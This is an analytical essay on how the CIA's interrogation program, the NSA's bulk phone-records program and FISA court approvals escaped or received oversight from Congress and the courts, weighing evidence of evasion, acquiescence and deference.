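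The evidence about the White House is more mixed. The committee found that the CIA gave officials there inaccurate accounts of how well the program worked. It also found no CIA record of Bush being briefed on the specific techniques before April 2006. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Graphic report on CIA interrogations, torture released by Senate panel* (2014) reports that the CIA had prepared a briefing for him in August 2002, but White House aides said he would not receive it. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he was briefed in 2002 and approved the techniques. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, told the inspector general that he had never discussed them with the president. If the CIA's records are right, the president's staff kept him from a briefing the CIA was ready to give.

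### One success, from the briefing to the files

The CIA defended the program chiefly by crediting it with stopping specific plots and catching specific terrorists. The committee examined the twenty examples the agency used most and judged all of them wrong in fundamental respects. One was the capture of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks.

In his speech of September 6, 2006, which the CIA had vetted, Bush said that under the new techniques Abu Zubaydah had identified Ramzi bin al-Shibh, an accomplice of Mohammed, and that information from the two men then helped in "the planning and execution" of the operation that caught Mohammed. In February 2007, a CIA officer similarly testified to the Senate committee that Abu Zubaydah "really pointed us towards" Mohammed and how to find him.

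The files that the Senate Intelligence Committee read give a different account. The CIA learned of a man whom the study calls Asset X in the spring of 2001. That autumn he offered to find Mohammed through people he knew, but the agency would not pay what its own case officer recommended, and he stopped cooperating. The CIA recruited him in 2002 and then nearly lost him again. His new case officer cabled headquarters for guidance, but the cables went to a computer compartment that nobody was reading any more. Hearing nothing, the officer prepared to end the relationship. A colleague who had handled Asset X before happened to be visiting, overheard the discussion, recognized the names and persuaded the base to wait. Early in 2003 Asset X traveled to Islamabad, unexpectedly found himself with Mohammed, and texted his handler: "I M W KSM." Pakistani officers captured Mohammed on March 1. One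 of the CIA officers who ran Asset X said the capture had been a human-source operation "pretty much from start to finish".

The CIA answered in June 2013 that detainees had helped indirectly. It said Abu Zubaydah's information led to bin al-Shibh, whose information helped in questioning another prisoner, and that the visiting officer recognized Asset X's value because of that prisoner's answers. Chambliss and colleagues similarly call detainee reporting "pivotal" to keeping the source. The committee replied that the visiting officer had been on the team that handled Asset X earlier, and that the team knew about his access before the other prisoner was caught. It also noted that the CIA had not offered this explanation before 2013.

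The committee has the stronger argument, since the CIA's own files show that in 2001, before the agency held Abu Zubaydah, Asset X was offering to find Mohammed. Even if the CIA were right, the interrogations would only have helped stop it from dismissing its best source. A senator listening to the 2007 testimony would not have known that such a source existed.

The CIA also falsely told its inspector general that information from Mohammed had helped lead to the arrest of Saleh al-Marri, an al-Qaeda agent in the United States. The FBI had arrested al-Marri in December 2001, fifteen months before the CIA took custody of Mohammed. The CIA has admitted the error, though it maintains that Mohammed's information helped to prosecute al-Marri.

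### The CIA and the Republican minority reply

In its formal response of June 27, 2013, the CIA (2013) accepted that some of what it had told Congress was inaccurate or imprecise and listed its own failures in running the program. It denied that it had resisted oversight or deliberately misled anyone. It argued that the committee's account could be true only if officials at every level, including three directors, had kept up a conspiracy for years.

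That is a serious objection to a charge of lying, but officers could evade oversight without lying. Those who believed the program saved lives could repeat the same flattering examples to each new audience without agreeing to deceive it. The CIA's general counsel, Stephen Preston, later conceded more than the official response did. Senator Mark Udall, a Colorado Democrat, reported in the *Additional Views* that Preston had admitted in written answers that the CIA's efforts "fell well short" of current standards for informing the committees and that some briefings had included "inaccurate information".

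The Republicans objected mainly to the study's method, since the committee interviewed no CIA officers for it. In *Additional Minority Views*, Coburn, Chambliss and colleagues contrasted this with the committee's 2004 investigation of prewar intelligence on Iraq, which drew on interviews with more than two hundred officials and won unanimous support. The Democrats explained that in August 2009 the attorney general widened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations, and the CIA would not compel employees in legal jeopardy to testify. Republicans withdrew from the study soon afterward for the same reason. But the staff could have interviewed people between August 2012, when the inquiry closed without charges, and April 2014, when the committee voted to release the summary. They relied instead on interviews that the inspector general and the CIA's historians had already conducted.

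Chambliss and colleagues counted more than 35 CIA briefings for Senate committee members and staff between 2002 and 2008, and more than 30 for the House committee. They argued that restricting the early ones was lawful and customary, and that because some briefings had no transcript, nobody could know how much the CIA had disclosed without interviewing those who attended. This is a fair warning against reading every gap in the files as a lie, but it also weakens their own case, because the number of briefings doesn't show that their contents were true. They conceded that the full committee "should have been briefed much earlier".

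Defenders of the program, Goss most directly, also argued that members of Congress had known about the techniques and had not objected. Graham disputes that this was true of him, and Harman's letter shows that it was not true of every member. It is a fair description of Roberts and a partly fair one of Pelosi.

### The search of the Senate's computers

The study led to a second conflict, over documents known as the Panetta review. While Panetta was director, CIA employees had summarized the records they were giving the committee, and Senate staff found some of these summaries on the computers the CIA had provided. Feinstein and Udall thought the summaries supported the study and contradicted the CIA's official response, and in late 2013 both asked for the full set. The CIA replied to Feinstein in a letter that the request raised "significant Executive branch confidentiality interests" and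 that her staff seemed to have one of the documents already. Martin Heinrich, another Democrat on the committee, complained in a statement reported by The Intercept (2014) that the agency had refused to engage with the study in good faith.

Feinstein made the dispute public in a speech to the Senate on March 11, 2014. She said CIA director John Brennan had told her in January that his employees had searched the committee's part of the computer network to learn how the committee had obtained the review. She believed the search might have violated the separation of powers and federal law. The CIA's acting general counsel had also asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting her staff. He had been a lawyer for the unit that ran the interrogation program, and his name appeared in the study more than 1,600 times. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked the Senate.

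In July the CIA's inspector general reported that two agency lawyers and three computer specialists had improperly gained access to the committee's files. He also found that the three specialists had not been candid with his investigators and that the accusation against the Senate staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized to Feinstein and Chambliss, then appointed an accountability board led by Evan Bayh, a former senator. In January 2015 the board recommended no discipline, concluding that the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed on what to do if the agency suspected a security breach. The Justice Department had already declined to pursue either side, and nobody was charged.

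Bayh's board may have been right that the rules were unclear. But the CIA was investigating how the committee that oversaw it had obtained evidence the CIA wanted to withhold, and CIA lawyers responded with a criminal complaint. The committee was vulnerable to this because it had agreed to keep its working files on CIA computers.

### Who kept whom from knowing

| Overseer | Told? | Accurate and complete? | Able to act? | Acted? | Verdict |
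|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, 2002 | Yes, after the techniques were in use | No, and the CIA ignored his questions | – | – | Evasion |
| Roberts, February 2003 | Yes | No, but he knew enough to investigate | Yes | Dropped the planned review | Mostly acquiescence |
| Harman, on the tapes, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Not alone | Objected in writing | Knew but was powerless |
| Other Senate committee members, before September 2006 | No | – | – | – | Evasion |
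| Full Senate committee, from September 2006 | Yes | No | Partly | Voted for limits, which Bush vetoed | Evasion, though it acted on what it knew |
| Justice Department lawyers | Yes | No | Yes | Approved without checking | Evasion, with some acquiescence |

Evasion explains more of this case than of Stellar Wind, where the White House mainly relied on telling very few people, because here the CIA misinformed even the few it told. The falsehoods also concerned the point most likely to decide a doubtful legislator's position. A senator might accept near-drownings if they were the only way to stop an attack, and the CIA assured its overseers that they were. Rockefeller wrote that nobody had ever approved the techniques merely to learn "useful information".

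The overseers' acquiescence mattered most at the start. By February 2003 at least three congressional leaders knew that the CIA was using harsh methods. They could have objected or asked for an independent check without knowing whether the methods worked, but only one of the three wrote a letter.

A later vote in Congress gives some evidence of what better-informed committees would have done. About a year after the CIA briefed all the committees' members, House and Senate negotiators added a clause to the 2008 intelligence bill limiting the agency to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. Both chambers passed the bill in February 2008. The briefings were not the only cause, since the program was public by then and the Democrats had taken control of Congress in 2007. Bush vetoed the bill on March 8, and the limit did not take effect until President Obama ordered it in January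 2009.

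## Why informed committees defer: the phone-records program, 2006 to 2015

The NSA kept collecting Americans' phone records after Stellar Wind ended, and far more of Congress knew about it this time. In 2006 the FISA court began ordering phone companies to supply the records under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed soon after September 11 to give investigators more power. The records showed the numbers involved in each call and its date, time and length, but not what anyone said. According to Bendix and Quirk, Congress had meant the FBI to use Section 215 against particular suspects, and the law did not mention the NSA. From 2007 the executive branch regularly briefed the intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers about the program. The committees left it alone until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed it in June 2013.

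### What the committees and other members received

The committees had access to the FISA court's documents as well as the briefings, and they also heard about problems. In June 2009 the NSA sent the House intelligence committee a memo about the agency's review of the program (ACLU, *June 29, 2009 NSA Notification Memorandum to HPSCI*, 2013).

Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2009, so members outside these committees would soon have to vote on it. In September Silvestre Reyes, the House intelligence chairman, asked for a paper describing the program, and in December the Department of Justice (2009) sent a five-page paper. It said the court's orders covered "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies", including calls made entirely within the United States. It did not explain how everyone's calls could be "relevant" to an investigation, as the law required.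 Members could read it only in a secure committee room with staff present, and they could not copy it or take notes away.

Both chambers invited their members to read the paper before renewing Section 215 for a year in February 2010. *Congress is Still Naked* (Wittes and Chong, 2013) quotes the letter to every senator from Dianne Feinstein and Kit Bond, the Senate committee's leaders, and a House floor announcement by Alcee Hastings of the House committee.

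In February 2011 the Department of Justice (2011) sent both committees an updated paper and again asked them to show it to all members. The Senate committee did so, but the House committee, now under the Republican Mike Rogers, did not. His spokeswoman, quoted in the International Business Times' *NSA FISA Surveillance Programs*, said the paper alone did not fully explain the program, and that Rogers had instead held classified briefings, open to all members, that covered everything in it. Bendix and Quirk suspect he feared opposition from the many new Republicans who distrusted government power, though they admit they do not know his reasons.

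In May 2011 the House voted 250 to 153 to renew Section 215 for four years. emptywheel's *65 2010 House Freshmen Re-Authorized PATRIOT with No Notice of Section 215* counts 65 first-term members who voted yes without having been invited to read the paper. If 49 of them had switched sides, the bill would have failed. Wittes and Chong think that outcome very unlikely, because the House refused to stop the program even after it became public. But that later vote was very close, so it hardly settles the question.

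Nobody has published a count of the members who read either paper. Rogers said that "very few members" accepted his invitations to quarterly counterterrorism briefings and that others skipped the briefings on phone records. Jim Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican who helped write the PATRIOT Act and pressed to make Section 215 permanent, attended no classified briefing on its use. Steny Hoyer, the second-ranking House Democrat, attended a briefing in 2011. He told The Washington Times (2013) that it might have mentioned the phone program, but he could not recall for certain.

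Wittes and Chong conclude that "any member who didn't know what was going on, didn't want to know". This is nearly true of senators, who twice had the chance to read the five-page paper. But the letter from Feinstein and Bond said only that the paper concerned "important intelligence collection". Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, said she had never heard of the program, even when she was the senior Republican on the Homeland Security Committee. "Well, how can you ask when you don't know the program exists?" she said in Michigan Public's *What did Congress really know about NSA tracking* (2013). The new House members have a better excuse than Collins, since their own committee kept the paper from them and nobody has published what the briefers said instead.

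Members of Congress who asked for information did not always get it either. After the exposure, Representatives Morgan Griffith and Alan Grayson requested documents about the NSA from the House committee. Common Dreams' *Members of Congress denied access to basic information about NSA* (2013) reported that neither had received any.

### Whom did James Clapper deceive?

On March 12, 2013, at a public hearing of the Senate intelligence committee, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper said. When Wyden pressed him, he added, "Not wittingly." The answer was false. According to Wyden's office, Wyden had sent Clapper the question a day earlier and gave Clapper's office a chance to amend the answer after the hearing (*Wyden Statement Responding to Director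 Clapper's Statements About Collection on Americans*, 2013).

Clapper's explanations of his testimony changed after Snowden's disclosures, according to *James Clapper's testimony one year later* (Contorno, 2014). He first said he had meant that the NSA did not "voyeuristically" read Americans' emails. He then described his answer as the "least untruthful" he could give. Later, he wrote in a letter that the answer was "clearly erroneous" and that he had been thinking of a different program, aimed at foreigners.

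Many people accused Clapper of lying to Congress, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper "Lie," and the Senate Intelligence Committee* argues that he could not have meant to deceive the committee, because Wyden and all the other members already knew the true answer. He deceived the public, and the committee let him. It could have announced that the hearing record contained errors without revealing any secret, but it said nothing.

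This is mostly right, but Collins had joined the committee that year, and in June she said that nobody had briefed her on the program. Clapper may therefore have misled at least one senator on the committee, along with any of the hundreds of legislators outside the committees who heard his answer and had not read the papers.

Robert Turner, a national security lawyer at the University of Virginia, blamed Wyden for forcing Clapper to choose between lying and revealing a secret. But Clapper could have declined to answer, as he did with other questions at the same hearing, or asked to reply in closed session, as officials often do. Turner objects that declining would have revealed to enemies that the answer was yes. That might justify Clapper's answer that day, but it does not explain why the committee left a false statement in its public record for three months.

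### How Bendix and Quirk divide the blame

Bendix and Quirk studied declassified documents and five years of hearings and floor debates on the PATRIOT Act to learn how Congress had lost control of domestic surveillance. They blame the executive for the early years, when Bush started collecting phone records in secret and kept nearly all legislators out. For the years after 2007, they put more of the blame on Congress. It had the facts and a law that was about to expire, but it neither stopped the collection nor wrote rules for it.

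Most of their evidence comes from the 2011 debate. House leaders held no committee session to amend the renewal bill and restricted debate on the floor. Rogers and Lamar Smith, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, told members that Section 215 orders obtained the same documents as a grand jury subpoena, which prosecutors use to demand records in a criminal case. They did not mention that the orders covered millions of calls a day. In the Senate, Wyden and Mark Udall proposed an amendment to declassify the program, and Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, used a procedural maneuver to block a vote on it. In these cases senior legislators, not the NSA, kept other legislators from learning about the program or debating it.

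The study acknowledges that it could draw only on the public debates, not the closed ones, so it cannot establish what members asked in private or how many read the papers. It infers widespread ignorance largely from members' shock in 2013, but a politician who had voted for an unpopular program had good reason to sound shocked. Sensenbrenner's absence from the briefings is firmer evidence because he admitted it himself.

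Bendix and Quirk also suspect that a fully informed Congress would still have approved extensive collection, but with tighter limits to protect privacy. If they are right, neglect and secrecy mainly deprived Americans of those limits, rather than of a decision to end the program.

### Why members defer

Zegart argued that overseeing intelligence agencies wins members of Congress few votes, and her counts of hearings and of members with intelligence experience fit this explanation. Bendix and Quirk add that no powerful group lobbies for privacy, and that the public has usually been willing to give up some privacy for protection against even vague threats. Because the phone program was secret, a member who fought it could not have told her voters what she was opposing.

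Members also get nearly all their facts from the agency they are judging. At most congressional hearings, witnesses from different sides contradict each other. The Daily Herald's *Lawmakers say obstacles limit oversight of NSA surveillance* reports that members heard only from government officials at the 2010 and 2011 briefings on phone records. Members told its reporter that officials gave details only when someone asked precisely the right question. Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat who had served on the House committee, said that officials hid behind "a flurry of tech speak". In The Nation's *Can Congress Oversee the NSA?*, Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican outside the committee, described guessing at random, with questions such as whether the government had a moon base or a talking bear.

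Feinstein denied that the Senate committee depended on what the agencies chose to report. "They come before us, and we ask the questions," she said in KPBS's *The Challenge Of Keeping Tabs On The NSA's Secretive Work*. But a committee that questions the NSA about its own program still gets the NSA's account. In October 2013 she wrote that NSA surveillance had interrupted 54 terrorist events. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog within the executive branch, examined the 54 cases and found that only twelve involved records collected in the United States. The phone program had made no concrete difference in any of those involving a threat to the country. Feinstein had led the committee since 2009 and could have asked for the same breakdown.

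A large and independent staff could have done that checking for her. Each senator on the committee may choose one full-time aide with full access to its secrets, but House members must share the committee's staff, many of whom used to work for the agencies. Former officers know which questions to ask, but they may share their old colleagues' assumptions, and a skeptical House member has no aide of her own to test what they tell her. Saxby Chambliss, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, said the committee lacked the manpower to look into every program.

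Party leaders choose the members of the intelligence committees, and they may favor people who already trust the agencies. The evidence for this in the phone-records case is thin. When skeptics on the committees proposed changes, such as leaving the records with the phone companies, majorities of both parties easily defeated them. Leaders might have selected sympathetic members, but most members might also have found the program convincing, and either would explain the votes. The leaders also didn't keep all the critics out, since Wyden, Udall and Holt all had seats.

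Fear of blame also encourages deference. A legislator who restricts surveillance will be accused of causing any attack that follows, whether or not the program would have helped. Leaving surveillance alone is much less risky, because people seldom learn that the government has looked through their records. In a November 2014 debate on reform, Senator Marco Rubio warned of "a horrifying result" if Congress weakened surveillance. Collins, who had complained the year before that nobody told her about the phone program, now asked why anyone would weaken the intelligence agencies when the threats were so great. Bendix and Quirk note that the critics of reform offered no evidence that the program had helped investigators.

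Finally, secrecy prevents the few members who do object from finding allies. Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, attended several briefings but could not tell colleagues why the law needed changing. Members who knew about the program "can't say it," he said, "so how do you change it?" In February 2010 Senator Russ Feingold told the Senate that Section 215 "has been misused", then said that he could not elaborate. Wyden warned in May 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had interpreted Section 215. Colleagues who had not read the paper had to weigh his hints against committee chairmen's assurances that the law was routine.

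Secrecy even gives members a reason to avoid being informed. Sensenbrenner called the classified briefings a "rope-a-dope operation", by which he meant that anyone who attended could no longer discuss the subject freely. His complaint is less convincing because he was campaigning to make the law permanent at the time.

### Oversight that waits for complaints

Congress neglects most agencies most of the time, and some political scientists do not consider this a failure. In a 1984 article, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police-patrol" oversight from "fire-alarm" oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators routinely inspect a sample of an agency's work to look for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to find out what an agency is doing and to complain about it, and then they deal with the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz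 argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire-alarm oversight because it takes less of their time, directs them to problems that somebody cares about, and earns them gratitude for solving those problems.

Relying on complaints works tolerably well for overseeing an agency that pays farm subsidies, because a farmer who does not get his check will call his representative. It works badly for a secret program, because people whose phone records the NSA had collected had no way of knowing it and so could not complain. Few hearings are therefore a worse sign for an intelligence committee than for an agriculture committee, since an intelligence committee that does not inspect may never hear of a problem.

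The phone companies did know about the program, and they once objected in a limited way. After Stellar Wind was exposed in December 2005, they feared lawsuits and threatened to stop supplying records unless a court ordered them to. The government got the court orders, which removed the companies' main reason to object, since they had been worried about their own liability rather than their customers' privacy. Seven years later, Snowden broke the law to reveal the program to the public. Lee Hamilton, who had served for many years on the House intelligence committee, said, "It took a leaker to do it."

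### Were the committees captured?

Holt said that agency officials tried to "ingratiate" themselves with members by letting them try the tools of the trade, and he and several colleagues once fired high-caliber weapons at a CIA range. Such outings are consistent with capture, but they do not show that any member changed a vote because of them, and Holt remained a persistent critic of the agencies.

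Members who supported the program pointed out that the FISA court had approved it and that it did not record what people said, and they thought it might catch a terrorist inside the United States. None of these reasons depended on loyalty to the NSA. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2013) wrote that the NSA's violations of the program's rules had been "uniformly unintentional" and that the agency had found and reported them itself. Rogers said that his committee asked hard questions and argued over the program behind closed doors. He also insisted that a member could dislike the program and still accept that the committee had checked its legality.

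Jay Rockefeller is a useful test of whether capture explains deference, because he had protested about Stellar Wind and the interrogations. He knew about the phone program, and in August 2013 his spokeswoman said the committees had "kicked the tires on these programs very hard". If the agencies had captured him, they had done so after years of treating him badly. However, he had told an interviewer in June that he never felt adequately briefed. His party also held the White House by then, and Bendix and Quirk observe that members of the president's party care more about defending the executive than about checking it. Partisanship explains his change at least as well as capture does.

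Committees may also restrain agencies out of public view, as Snider found they sometimes did with covert action. The NSA's bulk collection of email records may be a similar case. Wyden and Udall, two Democrats on the Senate committee, said they had spent much of 2011 demanding proof that the program worked. They complained that officials had "significantly exaggerated" its effectiveness even in top-secret briefings, the Press Herald reported. The program ended that year. But Bendix and Quirk say it ended because the FISA court withdrew its approval over violations, so the senators' pressure may not have been the cause.

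On the available evidence, capture is not needed to explain why most members went along. They had a plausible reason to approve of the program and little incentive to look for reasons against it. The stronger charge is that the committees' leaders kept other members from judging for themselves, as Rogers did when he withheld the paper and when he compared Section 215 orders to subpoenas.

### What publicity changed

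On July 24, 2013, seven weeks after the first newspaper stories, the House voted on an amendment by Amash and John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, to stop the bulk collection. It failed 205 to 217. ProPublica's *Who Missed House Vote 412 (July 24, 2013)?* (2015) records that twelve members did not vote. The amendment would have passed if seven members had switched from no to yes. Two years earlier, a comfortable majority had renewed Section 215 unchanged. That vote was on a different question, but once members could describe the program in public, they came close to ending it.

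Publicity had less effect on the committees' leaders. In August Feinstein and Rogers announced reviews of the program that aimed to raise public confidence in it. John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, called Snowden a traitor and defended the program days after its exposure. But by the following year he endorsed a bill to stop the government from storing the records, saying that people would be more comfortable with that arrangement. The House passed the bill in May 2014, but Republicans blocked a stricter version in the Senate that November, when the rise of the Islamic State had revived fears of terrorism.

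Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015. *USA Freedom Act*, the House Judiciary Committee's summary of the reform, gives the votes as 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, tried to renew the old law unchanged and then to weaken the bill. PBS's *Congress sends NSA phone records bill to Obama* quotes his complaint that the bill took a tool from "our warfighters at exactly the wrong time". Nearly a dozen of his fellow Republicans voted against him.

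Publicity was one of several causes. Section 215 was about to expire, so Congress had to act. A federal appeals court had ruled the bulk collection illegal a week before the House vote. The intelligence agencies also supported the compromise, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*, a column for librarians. But Congress had renewed Section 215 unchanged when it was about to expire in 2010 and 2011. And the challengers could not have brought the court case without knowing that the program existed.

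### Applying the four questions

| Overseer | Told? | Accurate and complete? | Able to act? | Acted? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities on the intelligence committees, 2009 to 2013 | Yes | Yes about its scope, doubtful about its value | Yes | Approved | Acquiescence |
| Wyden and Udall | Yes | Enough to object | Not alone | Proposed changes and gave public warnings | Knew but were powerless |
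| Other senators, 2010 and 2011 | Offered the paper | Yes about its scope, without the legal argument | Yes | Most renewed the law | Mostly acquiescence |
| First-term House members, 2011 | Not offered the paper, but invited to briefings | Unknown | Yes, if they had known | Most renewed the law | Uninformed, mainly because of their own committee |

The first row shows the clearest case of acquiescence so far. The committees knew that the NSA was collecting records of nearly everyone's calls, they had years to think about it, and they could have tried to change the law each time it came up for renewal. Inflated claims about the program's value could excuse some of their support, but they could have asked for proof.

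The last row fits neither of the two main explanations. In 2011 the executive branch asked for every member of the House to see the paper, but the House intelligence committee held it back. The executive branch therefore had not hidden the paper from the new members, and those members could hardly acquiesce in something they had not heard of.

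## How the FISA court approves surveillance programs

Members of Congress who defended the phone-records program often pointed out that the FISA court had approved it. The court seemed better placed than any committee to stop a bad program, because the NSA could not get the records without a court order and the judges did not have to win elections. But over its history the court has approved nearly everything the government has formally requested, and critics call it a rubber stamp. Its judges reply that the published approval rate leaves out most of what they do.

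### From a draft to an order

An ordinary request, such as one to tap a suspected spy's phone, usually begins at the FBI. Agents gather the facts, and the bureau's rules require them to keep a file with a document supporting every factual claim. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division then write the application, which must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone or account to be monitored.

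Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the next steps in a letter to Senator Patrick Leahy. At least seven days before it wants a ruling, the government sends the court a proposed application, a nearly final version without the officials' signatures. One of the court's staff lawyers checks it against the law, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes the judge an analysis of its weaknesses. The judge reads both and forms a preliminary view. She may be ready to sign, or want more facts, a shorter order or a hearing. The staff lawyer tells the government, which can revise the application, ask for a hearing, proceed without changes or drop the request.

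If the government goes ahead, officials sign a final application and the judge rules on it. A judge who approves may add a supplemental order, often requiring the government to report back. A judge who refuses must give written reasons, and the government can appeal to the Court of Review. The government lost so rarely that the Court of Review did not hear its first case until 2002, 24 years after Congress created it.

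Much of this exchange happens by phone. Chin interviewed insiders for *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, a 2021 study. One of them, Andrew Weissmann, a former general counsel of the FBI, said that lawyers in criminal wiretap cases learn to put everything they tell the court in writing. He was confident that FISA lawyers did not. Walton says the court does keep the staff lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes, so whoever handles a renewal can see what worried the last judge.

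### Who decides, and whom they hear

The Chief Justice of the United States picks the court's eleven judges from the federal district courts for limited terms, and nobody else has to approve his choices. The judges take week-long turns on duty in Washington and rely on permanent staff lawyers, who know the court's past decisions but do not act as opposing counsel to the government. One outside lawyer who had worked with the court told Chin that the same people used the same forms again and again, with "no fresh eyes in the process".

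The judges normally hear only from the government. Ordinary search warrants work this way too, and Congress copied that model in the 1978 law. But people know when the police search their house, and they can challenge the warrant if they are charged. James Carr, who served on the FISA court from 2002 to 2008, told Congress that the target of a FISA order almost never gets that chance. Companies that receive orders may contest them. When Walton wrote in 2013, only Yahoo had fought a surveillance directive in the court, and it had lost.

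The Carter Page case shows what can go wrong when nobody disputes the government's facts. In 2016 and 2017, four judges in turn approved FBI applications to surveil Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the applications contained factual errors and left out evidence in Page's favor. The department then conceded that at least two of the four applications had not justified the surveillance. The inspector general also sampled 29 other applications. Four had no supporting file, and the files for the other 25 averaged about twenty problems each. A judge can question the claims in an application but has no easy way to discover what the FBI omitted.

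### Outside advisers since 2015

After Snowden's disclosures, some members of Congress wanted to give the court a permanent advocate for privacy. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 instead created a panel of at least five outside lawyers with security clearances, called amici (from *amicus curiae*, "friend of the court"). A judge must appoint one when a request involves a "novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless she finds the appointment "not appropriate". An amicus needs permission to see court papers or consult another amicus, and cannot appeal.

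Judges used the exception almost immediately. In June 2015 Judge Dennis Saylor conceded that a legal question was significant and probably novel but appointed nobody because he thought the answer was obvious. The FISA court and the Court of Review together made four appointments in 2015, one in 2016 and none in 2017. John Cline, the only panel member with much experience of defending people in FISA cases, resigned that December without having received a case.

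Amici appointed to a case could not always see the documents they needed. In 2015 Amy Jeffress reviewed the FBI's rules for handling messages collected under Section 702, the 2008 law that allowed warrantless collection aimed at foreigners abroad. Her argument depended partly on how the rules differed from those the court had approved in 2011, but she did not have access to the 2011 rules.

Patel and Koreh's *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021) examined the first five years and found that amici had mostly not changed the court's decisions. The court imposed a remedy in only one public case with an amicus, and that remedy was modest. The evidence was incomplete because the government had released briefs from only six of the thirteen cases in which amici were known to have filed them. Amici may also have influenced cases they never joined. From 2017 to 2020, the government withdrew or changed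 seven applications after the court said it was considering appointing an amicus, though one amicus told Chin that the government might have found the information in another way.

Judges have used amici more readily since then. In 2024 Congress required the court to appoint one for its reviews of Section 702, unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments that year, and no judge invoked an exception. In January 2025 the court appointed an amicus to consider the FBI's request to use a secret surveillance technique, and then refused the request. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2025), the FBI had not shown probable cause that foreign agents were using each of the places or accounts it wanted to monitor. Congress had created the amicus panel for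 cases like this one, though the refusal does not prove that the amicus changed the judge's mind.

### Is the court a rubber stamp?

The FISA court granted 18,742 warrants from 1979 to 2004 and rejected four, or about one in 4,700, according to Surf Wiki's copy of Wikipedia's article on the court.

The court's approval rate for 2025 depends heavily on whether one counts final or proposed applications. In its annual letter to Congress, the Department of Justice (2026) reported 254 final applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. Of these, 250 involved electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and changed the proposed order in eight. The letter also gives the court administrator's count, which starts from proposed applications and includes those the government dropped after learning that the judge would refuse. Of the 257 requests in that count, the court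 granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

| Requests counted, 2025 | What counts as approval | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final, electronic surveillance | Any approval | 250 of 250 | 100% |
| Final, electronic surveillance | Approval without changes to the order | 242 of 250 | 97% |
| Proposed, surveillance and searches | Approval of at least part | 254 of 257 | 99% |
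| Proposed, surveillance and searches | Approval of the whole, with or without changes | 239 of 257 | 93% |
| Proposed, surveillance and searches | Approval without substantive changes | 157 of 257 | 61% |

The court approved every final request for electronic surveillance but changed or refused nearly two in five of the requests it saw, so both its critics and its defenders can cite accurate figures.

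The same argument took place in 2013, with less data. In a letter of October 11, Walton (2013) reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted from July through September had undergone substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. He warned that deciding which changes were substantial, and whether the court alone had caused them, "can be a judgment call". Brenner (2013), in *The Data on FISA Warrants*, used this figure to defend the court, writing that it "bounces a quarter" of applications. This is an overstatement, since Walton counted changes rather than refusals. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, told CIO that the number was "practically useless" without knowing how hard the court had pushed. Texas Public Radio (2013) pointed out that Walton's account of frequent meetings between court staff and government lawyers could also suggest that the two worked as close partners.

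James Boasberg, who presided over the court until 2021, made the judges' case again at a privacy conference on March 30, 2026. He said that about 20% of applications had to change before the court approved them, MLex (2026) reported. He said judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the suspect, rather than his wife, will use a particular computer.

A high approval rate does not show that judges are careless, because the Justice Department's lawyers know what the court will accept and can abandon a weak application before it enters the statistics. Walton pointed out that judges in ordinary criminal cases refused only five of 13,593 wiretap applications from 2008 through 2012, a lower refusal rate than the FISA court's. But criminal judges may also be too lenient, so the comparison does not show that the FISA court is strict enough.

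Frequent modifications do not show that the judges are strict either, because a modification can narrow a request severely or merely add a reporting requirement. The court modified or at least partly denied 26% of surveillance and search requests in 2024 and 39% in 2025. The share may have risen because the judges became tougher or because the government's drafts got worse.

Comparisons over longer periods are even less reliable. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court denied 26 applications in full in 2017, compared with 21 in the roughly forty years before Trump took office. But for most of those forty years the published figures covered only final applications, while the 2017 figure includes drafts the government dropped.

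All of these percentages also give every order the same weight, whether it authorizes collecting the records of nearly everyone's phone calls or tapping one spy's phone.

### Approving whole programs

In 1978 Congress gave the court the familiar judicial job of deciding whether the evidence justified watching a particular target. Starting in 2004, the government also asked it to approve whole surveillance programs. James Robertson, who resigned from the court in 2005, said this turned it into "something like an administrative agency" that wrote rules for others to follow.

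The FISA court issued its first program order on July 14, 2004. That March, the Justice Department had refused to certify parts of Stellar Wind, objecting mainly to the bulk collection of internet metadata. Bush halted that collection, and the government asked the court to authorize it. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who already knew about the warrantless version, approved the collection in a long written opinion.

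She relied on a law about pen registers, devices that record the numbers a phone dials. The law required only that the information be relevant to a terrorism investigation, and she accepted that the NSA had to collect large amounts of innocent people's data to find unknown terrorists. As a condition, the NSA could search the data only for an address it had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism.

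On May 24, 2006, Judge Malcolm Howard signed the first order for bulk phone records under Section 215. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government had to seek renewal about every ninety days. In defense of the program, the Obama administration's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata under Section 215* (2013) pointed out that fourteen judges had signed 34 renewals by August 2013.

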